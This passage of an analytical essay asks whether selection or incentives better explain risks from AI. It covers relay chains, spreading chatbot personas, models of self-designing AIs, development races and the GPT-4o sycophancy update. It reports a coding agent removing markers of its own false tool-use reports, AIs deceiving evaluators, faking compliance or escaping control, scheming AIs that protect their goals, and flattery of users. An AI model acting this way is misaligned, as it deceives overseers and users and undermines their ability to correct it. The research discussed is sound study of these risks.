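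Researchers have run similar chains with language models, where each model rewrites a text and passes it to the next. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent an invented news article about library repairs through 100 separate sessions of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, each time telling the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They tracked 26 details in the article and repeated the chain 100 times.

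On average, 8.8 details survived (34%). Names and places lasted better than percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt. If the model had lost details at a constant rate, about 21 would have remained after 20 relays, but most of the loss had happened by then, and the number settled at about nine. The model therefore dropped certain kinds of detail quickly and copied the rest almost perfectly, rather than making random slips. People who read the final versions found them more credible than the original but remembered fewer facts.

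As in human transmission chains, there is no selection among whole texts here. A memeticist could reply that each detail is a meme and that names lasted longer than percentages. *The dynamics of cultural systems* makes a similar point about human retelling. When ABCDEF becomes ADE, the story has changed, but one could also say that three of its parts survived. On that view, the chain involves selection, but only the kind that removes details, which cannot explain how anything new builds up.

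Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured where such chains end up. They gave 20 texts to six models with one of three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each chain had 50 steps. They then fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the first:

final value = I + s × initial value.

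Suppose the line for length is 400 + 0.2 × initial length. A text of 1,000 characters shrinks to 600, and one of 100 grows to 420. A text of 500 stays the same length, so 500 is the attractor, the value on which the chains converge. For a line with intercept I and slope s, the attractor is I ÷ (1 − s) and its strength is 1 − s, which is 0.8 here.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property they tested. Open-ended instructions made the attractors stronger, and fine-tuning the models to follow instructions moved some of them. Training therefore explains much of where the texts end up, without appealing to competition among them.

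When the instruction in the chains was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B's first output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic. A developer who tested only one step could therefore choose the wrong model. This useful prediction comes from the study of cultural transmission and does not depend on selection.

Selection occurs when somebody keeps some outputs and discards others. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which each generation of Llama 2 learned from text that the previous one had written. Separate runs drifted towards the same style, with more regular grammar and less variety. At the measured rate, 95% of the drift would be complete after 17 generations. Filtering the text for quality halved the rate, so the same drift would take about 33 generations. The two rates show how much selection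 among texts counteracts a bias in transmission, a comparison that memeticists could rarely make.

### Personas that users pass on

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 LessWrong post by Adele Lopez, describes chatbot personas, seen outside the laboratory, that wrote repeatedly about spirals, recursion and awakening. Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts and found many users who believed that their chatbot had woken up and who posted manifestos it had written. Some also posted "seeds", prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots, or "spores", files that describe a particular persona so that a user can restore it later. Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms its user, for instance by reinforcing false beliefs, and spreads in the process.

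People copy the seeds exactly by pasting them, but each chatbot has to use the prompt to construct the persona again. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the right sort of persona.

Much of the evidence suggests that the personas came from a common source rather than spreading mainly from user to user. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge in early April, just after OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The vast majority of cases began with that model, and the phenomenon faded in August, when OpenAI briefly retired GPT-4o. Some users complained that other people had stolen ideas they had developed with their chatbots, which suggests that the same themes had arisen independently. If most users got their persona directly from GPT-4o, the model was like Edmonds's bus timetable, the source everyone returns to. Its training, together with users' interest in mysticism,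 would explain the similarities.

Copying may have added to this, and a rough calculation shows how much copying it would take for seeds alone to sustain the personas. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that about 30% of cases reached the stage of a "project", such as spreading seeds. Suppose all of those users posted seeds and half of all attempts to use a seed worked. For each persona to lead to one more on average, about seven people would have to try each poster's seeds (0.3 × 7 × 0.5 ≈ 1). If only two did, seeds alone would not be enough.

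Researchers could trace the copying of seeds much as Bennett, Li and Ma traced chain letters. In *Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories* (2003), they worked out a family tree from similarities between the letters' texts. Researchers could look for odd misspellings or invented phrases that pass from one seed to later ones. Long chains of descent, with changes that made later seeds work better, would be good evidence of selection. Words such as "spiral" would not be good evidence, because GPT-4o might produce them for any user.

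The comments under Lopez's post repeated the old argument about memetics. One reader compared the post to a description of Christianity as a text that infects people, with no mention of what Christians believe. Another found it refreshing to study how the personas spread without discussing their beliefs. The first replied that predicting which personas will spread requires knowing what makes people pass them on, which is a matter of psychology. The first reader has the stronger argument, since even the claim that personas spread by asking for rights depends on how people respond to such requests.

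A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. A common idea in biology is that parasites tend to do less harm when they need a mobile host to spread. One possible prediction is therefore that personas that depend on users to post seeds will become milder over time, because a user who breaks down or loses all their friends will recruit fewer people. Researchers could test this by comparing early and late personas from the same lineage, provided they allowed for changes to the underlying models.

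### Counting copies of AI

Edmonds advised memeticists to begin with something mundane. He suggested legal phrases, because lawyers reuse the exact wording that has succeeded in court. Darwinian writers on AI have tended to begin instead with the fate of humanity or a major evolutionary transition, but AI offers plenty of mundane material.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on the site. Each agent's owner can describe its character in a text file. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), this file affects an agent's behaviour far more than other agents' reactions do. The files would make a convenient unit of selection, since a computer can check whether two of them are identical,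 and a saved history of edits shows which came from which. Some agents can also edit their own files, so researchers could separate the changes people made from those the agents made.

Researchers can also run the same AI agent a thousand times with a certain sentence in its file and a thousand times without it, and see whether the sentence makes other people more likely to copy the file. Students of human culture can't run this kind of experiment. It would measure the sentence's fitness separately from its spread, since a sentence might be common only because a popular template happened to include it.

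Researchers would have to avoid mistaking resemblance for inheritance. Two agents with unrelated files may behave alike because they run on the same model, and one file may produce different characters on different models. Running each file on each model would show whether a trait depends on the file or the model. The best unit of selection might be the file when the trait is a persona that users share, and the weights when it is an ability that comes from training.

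Some of the necessary records are private. Developers seldom publish how many copies of a model are running, and most conversations with chatbots never appear online. Public posts therefore overrepresent personas whose users like to post, and those personas are the most likely to look contagious.

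## Mathematical models of selection among AI systems

A complete record of which AI systems descend from which would show how a trait has spread so far, but predicting where it will end up requires a model. In an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had not offered one. Because evolutionary biology and economics have many mathematical models, Cowen asked why Hendrycks, who put the chance of doom above 80%, had relied on verbal argument.

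Cowen wanted any such model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first, so AIs will evolve to please people. Some users may want a ruthless assistant, but few employers look for ruthless employees. He also wanted it to include principal–agent contracts, which economists design to get good work from someone whose effort the employer cannot observe. If an AI shirked altogether, people might stop investing in it.

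Several models existed by the end of 2026, and they include Cowen's first idea. In some of them, that idea leads to a bad outcome because an AI can also please people by deceiving them.

### A tree of self-designed programs

In April 2026 the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris modelled a future in which AIs design their own successors. Unlike mutations in DNA, these redesigns almost never lead back to an earlier design. Harris therefore represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, in which each branch leads from a program to a successor it might design.

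The model has two main ingredients. Q(n, m) is the probability that program m, when it produces a successor, designs program n. People do not control this number, since it depends on how m works. They do control m's fitness, f(m), which is the amount of computing power they give to its successors. If y(m, t) is the amount of program m running in generation t, then

y(n, t + 1) = Σ Q(n, m) f(m) y(m, t), added up over all programs m.

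Suppose program A has a fitness of 2, and designs B 70% of the time and C 30% of the time. One unit of A produces 1.4 units of B and 0.6 of C. If B has a fitness of 3 and C a fitness of 1, the next generation contains 4.2 units descended from B and 0.6 from C. B's descendants make up 87.5% of the population.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model. Harris's simplest counterexample is a single line of programs, each of which designs one successor less fit than itself. People have no better program to fund, so fitness can fall to zero. In the Price equation, the transmission term accounts for the entire decline.

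A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to the success of its line. Suppose X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while Y has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one unit each, after ten generations X has 3 units of descendants and Y has 512. Harris measures this long-run success by the lineage exponent,

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows without limit,

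where Z(s) is the amount of descendants after s generations. It is the line's average growth factor per generation. A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes everything the descendant produces.

Harris then proves that average fitness converges to the highest value any program in the tree can reach, if this value is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies.

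For example, suppose that η is 5% and the highest reachable fitness is 2. Locked copies of the best programs double every generation. Programs that keep redesigning themselves can grow by a factor of at most 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, because at least 5% of their successors are locked. After 100 generations, the best locked lines will have grown about 170 times as much as the rest. The guarantee therefore holds because AIs that have stopped redesigning themselves eventually take over.

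If fitness has no upper limit, the guarantee fails. A new program can be so much fitter than its predecessors that its offspring vastly outnumber all the older locked copies, even if most of those offspring are useless. With η at 5%, nearly 95% of the programs running could have zero fitness while average fitness rises sharply. Even when fitness does converge, a single disastrous program along the way could do more harm than all the good ones can offset.

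### When deception adds to fitness

Harris's result about deception needs a further assumption, that an AI's fitness is the sum of what it earns through real capability and what it earns by deceiving the people who evaluate it:

f = f(capability) + f(deception).

He also assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so a deceptive AI is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. If the conditions for convergence hold as well, selection pushes both to their maximum. For example, if an AI can gain up to 10 units of computing power from capability and up to 3 from deception, the population converges on AIs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible, and each gets 13 units.

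The mathematics is sound, but the result depends mostly on the assumptions. Suppose that deceiving evaluators uses resources an AI could have spent on its tasks, so the best deceptive AI gets only 6 units from capability. Its total is then 9, and the honest AI with 10 wins. Harris's model excludes this case because it treats capability and deception as independent. It also assumes that deception gives an AI an advantage, which is the point on which Hendrycks and his critics disagree.

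Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage AIs gain from deceiving people, though they could still exploit flaws in the tests.

He acknowledges that the model is extremely simplified. Its AIs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people and other AIs do. They also cannot merge their code or reuse parts of earlier systems, although developers do both. When a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs, for example, two branches of the tree join.

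### How long selection takes

Harris's theorems describe what happens eventually. How long selection takes is easier to work out. Suppose a variant makes up 1% of a population and grows 10% faster per generation than everything else. At the start there is one copy of the variant for every 99 others, and this ratio is multiplied by 1.1 each generation. The variant reaches half of the population when

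1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 48 generations.

If the variant started at one in 10,000, it would need about 97 generations. If it started at 1% but had only a 1% advantage, it would need about 460.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count one cycle of training and deployment, lasting a few months to a year, as a generation. At three months to a year each, 48 generations would take 12 to 48 years. Customers can switch models without waiting for a new one, so a popular model might instead gain 10% on its rivals every month and reach half of the market in four years. A program that copied itself once a day would complete 48 generations in about seven weeks. Selection is therefore much more worrying in the ecosystem setting that Müller and colleagues describe than among models that a company trains and releases.

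A developer can spread the same trait much faster by training it into the model that every copy runs, which takes the trait from 1% to 100% of copies in a single update. The trait does not need a growth advantage, and users could even dislike it. For selection to determine which traits AI systems have, developers would have to go dozens of generations without changing a trait themselves, or the advantage would have to be far larger than 10%. A variant that doubled its numbers relative to the rest each generation would need only about seven generations.

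### Selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao compare selection with learning in a second paper, using a framework that Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published in 2011. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) illustrates this framework with copies of an AI agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. All copies face the same conditions at the same time. Only those that choose the rewarded action leave copies of themselves.

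A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of being right, at 80%. But if every copy does so, the whole lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards the rule. If a share f of the copies chooses the task and each successful copy leaves m copies, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth per generation is

log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f),

which is highest when f = 0.8. With m = 3, such a lineage grows by about 82% per generation in the long run, compared with 50% for a lineage that splits its copies equally. Each copy in the faster-growing lineage is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the best policy for a lineage differs from the best policy for a single copy.

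Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, ask how quickly a population recovers after the environment changes. In their example, the chance that the environment rewards a certain action rises from 40% to 60%. One copy in 10,000 already chooses that action 60% of the time, which is now best, and the rest still choose it 40% of the time. Lo and Zhao simulate three ways of adapting and measure how long the population takes to eliminate 99% of the growth it is losing:

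- Under Darwinian adaptation, behaviour is fixed and the better-adapted lineage has to outgrow the other, which takes about 145 generations.
- Under Lamarckian adaptation, the poorly adapted copies also learn. They close 10% of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation and pass on the improvement, which cuts the time to 22 generations.
- Under agent-directed adaptation, the agent also tries out a new variant of itself before learning. The variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half of it, and the population needs only 6.2 generations.

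When learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, the population needs 223 generations, longer than with no learning, because the slow learners improve just enough to stop the better-adapted lineage from replacing them. In the long run, learning is faster than selection only if the share of the gap it closes per generation exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the better-adapted lineage's initial advantage in logarithmic growth. In this example the threshold is about 7.8%. Retraining every copy at once far exceeds it, since that closes the whole gap in one generation.

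These comparisons assume that the agent learns in the right direction. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent then approaches the wrong behaviour just as quickly, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Lo and Zhao cite a case from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), in which coding agents rewrote their own code. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed when it had falsely reported using a tool. Harris's proposal to replace human judgement would not have prevented this, because the evaluation was already automated.

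Selection can eventually correct a wrong target because it depends on real results, not the evaluator's opinion, but this may be very slow. If the evaluator in the example aimed for 50% instead of 60%, the correct lineage would need roughly 450 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population. If a developer retrains every copy towards the wrong target, there is no correct lineage for selection to favour.

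### Copies that fail together

Copies of one AI model share weights and often run in the same data centres, so a single fault can stop all of them. In their paper on coexistence, Lo and Zhao show that this weakness could lead selection to favour AIs that help people, even if no AI in their mathematical model cares about people or plans ahead.

Each copy either spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people or uses everything for its own replication. Helping therefore slows a lineage's growth in normal times. But in a fraction p of generations a shared failure hits every copy, and people prefer to restore the copies that helped them. Suppose they restore only those, and the AIs cannot restore themselves. If a share f of the copies helps, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth is

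p log(f h) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − f c)),

where h is the number of copies that each restored copy leaves after a failure, and m is the number that a copy which does not help leaves in normal times. Growth is highest when f = p/c, or when every copy helps if p/c is more than 1. With a failure in 2% of generations and a cost of 10%, selection favours a lineage in which 20% of the copies help. Helping works like an insurance premium.

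The insurance that people provide by restoring helpful copies loses value if they make mistakes. If they restore 90% of the helpful copies and 10% of the unhelpful ones, the share of helpers that selection favours drops from 20% to about 8%. Once their accuracy falls below about 86%, selection favours no help. Selection also favours no help when people are perfectly accurate if the AIs can restore themselves at about a fifth of the rate that people can.

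Lo and Zhao also come close to Cowen's second idea by adding rewards and penalties, though they do not model contracts. If people give helpful copies enough extra resources to offset what they lose by helping, selection favours helping all the time. Penalties are less reliable. In one example without shared failures, complying with people's rules reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking compliance by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Inspectors wrongly penalise 10% of the compliant copies and miss 10% of the copies that openly ignore the rules. Compliance does best only if the penalty removes between 12% and 56% of a copy's offspring. Ignoring the rules does better if the penalty is lighter, and faking does better if it is heavier, because wrongly penalised compliant copies then lose too many offspring.

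Lo and Zhao's results depend heavily on the assumption that copies choose independently. If all the copies in a lineage made the same choice in each generation, the lineage could not insure itself by having some of them help, and it would do best by either always helping or never helping. The model also leaves out the companies that decide which AIs to train and release, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

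### Assumptions that researchers could measure

The theorems in these papers are what Sober calls consequence laws, which take as given how AIs inherit traits and what makes them fit. Depending on these assumptions, the same mathematics can show selection favouring honest or deceptive AIs, and helpful or selfish ones. Cowen was right that models would make the argument clearer, but their conclusions about AI depend on these assumptions, several of which researchers could measure.

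Inheritance is the easiest to study. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that compares coding agents' attempts at the same tasks to isolate the effects that pass from one generation to the next. Researchers could also estimate how much one round of retraining closes the gap between a model's behavior and the developer's target. If a developer wants a chatbot to agree with 10% of users' mistaken statements, and retraining lowers the rate from 30% to 12%, it has closed 90% of the gap, far above the 7.8% at which learning overtakes selection in Lo and Zhao's example.

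*Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an archive that roughly resembles Harris's locked copies. It keeps every agent the system has produced, so a bad change does not destroy the good agent it started from. Researchers could use such archives to count how often a successor performs at least as well as its parent. But Harris's theorem requires every possible program to have some minimum chance of preserving itself, and they could not establish that from the archives.

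Developers could measure fitness in Harris's sense from their own records, because they know how much computing power they give each model's successors. Outsiders can at least count descendants on Hugging Face. In Laufer and colleagues' family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, the base model had eighteen children, only two of which had children. A count after one generation would have missed the difference between those two and the other sixteen.

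Coding agents show a similar gap between immediate and long-run success. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that an agent's score on programming tests does not match its potential to produce better agents. The researchers therefore judge an agent by its descendants' pooled scores, a practical substitute for the lineage exponent. A developer that kept only the highest-scoring agents could discard the ancestors of better ones.

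Researchers could also easily test whether copies choose independently. They could give a thousand copies of a model the same choice between helping a person and finishing a task, and repeat this under many conditions. If about 20% helped each time, the lineage would have the kind of insurance Lo and Zhao describe. It would not have it if all the copies helped under some conditions and none under others, even if the average was still 20%.

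Experiments with human evaluators and competing AIs could test whether deception adds to fitness. Researchers cannot measure the highest fitness that any AI could reach, because it depends on programs that nobody has designed yet.

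## The same warnings stated in terms of incentives

An incentive account starts with what each company gains from its choices, whereas Lo and Zhao's model leaves companies out. Restating the Darwinian warnings about AI in terms of incentives is a good way to find out what selection adds to them, because anything that only selection can explain should be missing from the restated version.

### Hendrycks's argument without Darwin

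Most of what Hendrycks writes about competition translates easily:

1. Companies, armies and private people want AI agents for different jobs, so developers and users make different kinds.
2. Developers reuse code, data and designs that worked, because starting again costs more.
3. Customers choose the agents that do a job best for the price, and developers with worse agents copy the better ones.
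4. A company that hands work to AI sooner cuts its costs. Its rivals do the same or lose business.
5. Human checks cost money and slow the work down, so managers drop them after months without a correction.
6. Companies loosen the rules their agents follow when they expect to profit from it.
7. People reward answers that look right to them, so developers who train on their ratings get models that tell users what they want to hear.
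8. Managers keep an AI that would be expensive to remove.

Hendrycks already describes the step about looser rules mostly in terms of incentives. He imagines a company that lets its agents risk getting caught if the fines would not exceed the profits.

The step about human checks is clearer when stated in terms of incentives. Suppose a company spends $200,000 a year on checking its AI's work. Its managers think that without the checks, there would be a 1% chance each year of a mistake that costs the company $5 million, an expected loss of $50,000. Dropping the checks would therefore save $150,000 a year on average. If the same mistake would also cost other people $50 million, their expected loss is $500,000 a year, but the managers have no financial reason to count it unless a court or regulator makes the company pay. They might drop the checks even if the company had no rivals. Competition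 adds to the pressure, because a rival without checks can charge less.

Hendrycks freely mixes the language of evolution with the language of incentives, writing at one point that natural selection "creates incentives" for AI agents to act against human interests. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, first describes the spread of automation and then "re-frames" it in evolutionary terms.

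Some of his main remedies also follow from incentives alone. He wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aircraft, and companies and countries to cooperate so that they no longer have to compete at the expense of safety. His advice not to give AIs rights for several decades is more Darwinian, since he fears that rights would limit people's influence over which AIs are fittest.

The list stops before the end of his argument, where AIs seek power for themselves and persuade their overseers never to switch them off. None of its eight steps gives an AI a reason to do either.

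### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI setting out to take it. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill these roles, companies and governments would have less reason to look after people.

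Their economic argument rests mostly on incentives. AI is easy to copy and works without rest, and employers do not have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it. Workers and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make AI more necessary.

The argument about states has the same form. Governments will adopt AI because they fear falling behind other countries. A government funded by taxes on AI profits may then come to resemble one funded by oil revenue, which can neglect its citizens because it does not depend on their work.

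In their summary, however, Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist these pressures will eventually be "displaced by those who do not". This is a claim about selection, whereas an incentive account would predict that most resisters will give in before anyone displaces them. The studies of manufacturers suggest that displacement can be slow, so a company willing to accept lower profits might keep its human staff for years.

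Kulveit and colleagues rely openly on selection when they discuss culture, treating ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread. Until now these variants have needed human hosts, which has limited the harm they could do, because an ideology that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AIs could keep such an ideology going without people, and the limit would no longer apply.

Incentives can explain why someone would choose an AI companion with endless patience, or why a media company would use AI to make songs cheaply. They do not explain the limit on harmful ideologies, which never depended on anyone's intentions, so stating the warnings in terms of incentives does lose something, though perhaps not much. Boyd, Richerson and Soltis estimate that competition between groups takes centuries to spread a custom. If competition removes harmful ideologies as slowly, it has given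 little protection within any one lifetime.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this scenario feedback only makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who lose their jobs or their influence have a strong incentive to organise. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection by arguing that companies will use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion. Neither side has shown which pressure would be stronger, but an incentive account can include both because it has to consider who loses as well as who gains.

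### A race without selection

Ten years before Hendrycks's paper, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published a mathematical model of how competition could erode safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- μ measures how much skill matters. When it is high, a team gains little by taking risks.
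- s is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose all the teams take the same precautions, and one of them then cuts its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

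s = μ/(en),

or, if this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own.

If μ and e are both 1, two teams each take half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams minded each other's success only half as much, they would take full precautions and the chance of disaster would fall to zero.

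Information about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, or if both teams know both capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a close race is especially risky. More teams usually add to the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one.

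In this model, safety suffers because each team bears only part of the harm from the risks it takes and fears losing to the others. Nothing reproduces, and no careless team replaces a careful one, so the main warning about competition does not need selection. The model also gives more guidance than the claim that selection favours careless developers, since its formulas show how much the danger would fall if two teams merged or came to trust each other. But it covers a single race with a single winner, while real developers release one AI system after another and can watch what their rivals do.

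### What the translation loses

Selection can produce an outcome that everyone involved would like to avoid. Even if every developer wanted to go slowly, the fastest would still take over the market. But the prisoner's dilemma, one of the oldest examples in game theory, already explains how this can happen. If two developers would both rather slow down together than race, but each does better by racing no matter what the other does, both will race.

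Leading developers may be in roughly this position. Nolan (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the pace of development may have to allow society time to prepare.

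However, self-interest does not always lead to a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high, the leading firm pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

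For example, suppose both firms' profits grow by 4% a year if they race and by 2% if they keep pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms do better by keeping pace once that risk exceeds 2% a year. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a model of two countries in which self-interest can likewise favour a moratorium on superintelligence. A moratorium would probably be harder to sustain with more countries.

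Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their newest models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about information, but the teams in their model choose their precautions only once, so they cannot respond to cheating.

Restating the warnings in terms of incentives may also leave out people who ignore incentives. A founder might keep human checks on principle, lose money every year and never reconsider. An incentive account would wrongly predict that she drops them. But if the losses close her company, the industry still ends up with fewer checks. As Alchian argued, markets can favour a practice whatever its users were thinking.

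Ordinary game theory assumes that players respond to their payoffs, so it does not cover the founder. Evolutionary game theory can, because it has strategies that earn more become more common. The two theories often agree about where an industry could settle. If every player would do strictly worse by changing strategy alone, the outcome is stable whether players calculate their best strategy or the market eliminates those who earn less.

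Real people depart from simple calculation. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

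Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered prediction. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, players took more risks after their opponent had done so, and tended to take more when they were behind.

Nobody went out of business in this experiment, so selection did not cause the unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced the general pattern with an evolutionary model, but the model fitted best when selection was very weak and players often changed strategy at random. For selection to matter among AI developers, some of them would have to ignore their incentives until the market removed them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not look like such developers, because they refer to their rivals' conduct when they revise their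 safety rules.

Game theory is least useful for explaining traits that nobody chose or noticed, because its players choose among strategies they know about. A chatbot might happen to end its answers in a way that keeps people talking, without its developer or users being aware of it. If the chatbot gains users as a result, the trait will become more common although nobody planned it. Similarly, some features of real chain letters arose from copying errors.

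Even so, an unwanted trait is not always a sign of selection. Hendrycks tells the story of a dog in Paris that saved a child from drowning in 1908 and received a steak. The dog kept rescuing children until people realised it was pushing them into the river. The rewards produced an unwanted habit by changing one dog, not by favouring some dogs over others. A developer that rewards the wrong thing can give a model an unwanted trait in the same way.

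### From competing companies to selfish models

Competition among road haulage companies has produced powerful lorries, but those lorries don't try to preserve themselves. Similarly, a ruthless company may well prefer an obedient AI to one with goals of its own. The Darwinian wording makes it easy to miss that competition among companies need not give their products goals of their own, because it describes the companies and the models they sell in the same terms.

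Hendrycks defines "selfish" in terms of behaviour, not intentions, yet he also writes that selfish AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". His argument about competition among companies does not establish this claim about what goes on inside the AI.

In *The Resource Frame* (2026), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that the usual way of developing AI does not select for a drive to survive. All of a living organism's ancestors kept themselves alive long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else about it. AI developers instead select parameters (the numbers inside a model), designs, training procedures and data by how well the resulting system does its tasks. They do not normally reward a system for keeping itself running. Even a version that performs badly helps the training program find a better one, whereas an organism that dies without offspring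 contributes nothing to the next generation.

Drexler compares the process to the breeding of dogs and cattle, and expects it to produce systems that please people. He does not think this makes them safe, since social media companies have already harmed their users by giving them what appealed in the moment. He accepts that language models can pick up a concern for survival from human writing, but thinks developers can change a learned pattern more easily than a drive that everything else depends on.

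His argument counters the claim that any sufficiently capable AI will want to survive, since one design without that drive is enough to refute the claim. But Hendrycks worries that companies will choose a more profitable design over the safe one, and the argument doesn't address that.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, contains the best selectionist reply. It describes selection inside a single model, among "cognitive patterns". These are computations that influence what the model does, such as one that makes a robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. Training strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded behaviour, so a pattern can gain influence by aiming at whatever gets it rewarded, even though no whole model has to struggle for survival.

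The post describes three kinds of motivation that could all earn the highest possible reward:

- An AI might want the reward itself, or something closely tied to it.
- It might want something else in the long run, and behave well in training so that developers leave its goals alone and put it to use. The post calls such an AI a schemer.
- It might have a patchwork of narrower habits, each of which works in some situations.

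Only the schemer closely resembles the AI that Hendrycks fears, and the rewards alone do not favour it over the others. The outcome also depends on what the model learned from human text, how complicated each motivation is and what developers catch in testing. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the same behaviour in training can lead to very different results later, depending on the motive behind it.

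The reply shows that training could produce something like a drive for self-preservation, so Drexler's point about whole systems does not settle the matter. But the reply does not show that competition between companies makes their models selfish. The pressure it describes comes from the rewards a developer uses, and a monopolist using the same rewards would run the same risk. Competition matters only indirectly, for instance if it leaves developers less time to choose rewards and test the results.

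### One update in two vocabularies

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

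OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

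The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's checks before release tested for flattery. Managers gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease.

| | In terms of incentives | In terms of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Why the model flattered | Users often preferred agreeable answers, and OpenAI rewarded the model for pleasing them | Patterns that produced agreeable answers gained influence during training |
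| Why OpenAI released it | Good test results gave managers a reason to go ahead | The update did well by every measure OpenAI used, and none of them measured flattery |
| Why OpenAI withdrew it | Staff saw how it was treating users and judged that this was unacceptable | Staff applied a new standard, which the update failed |
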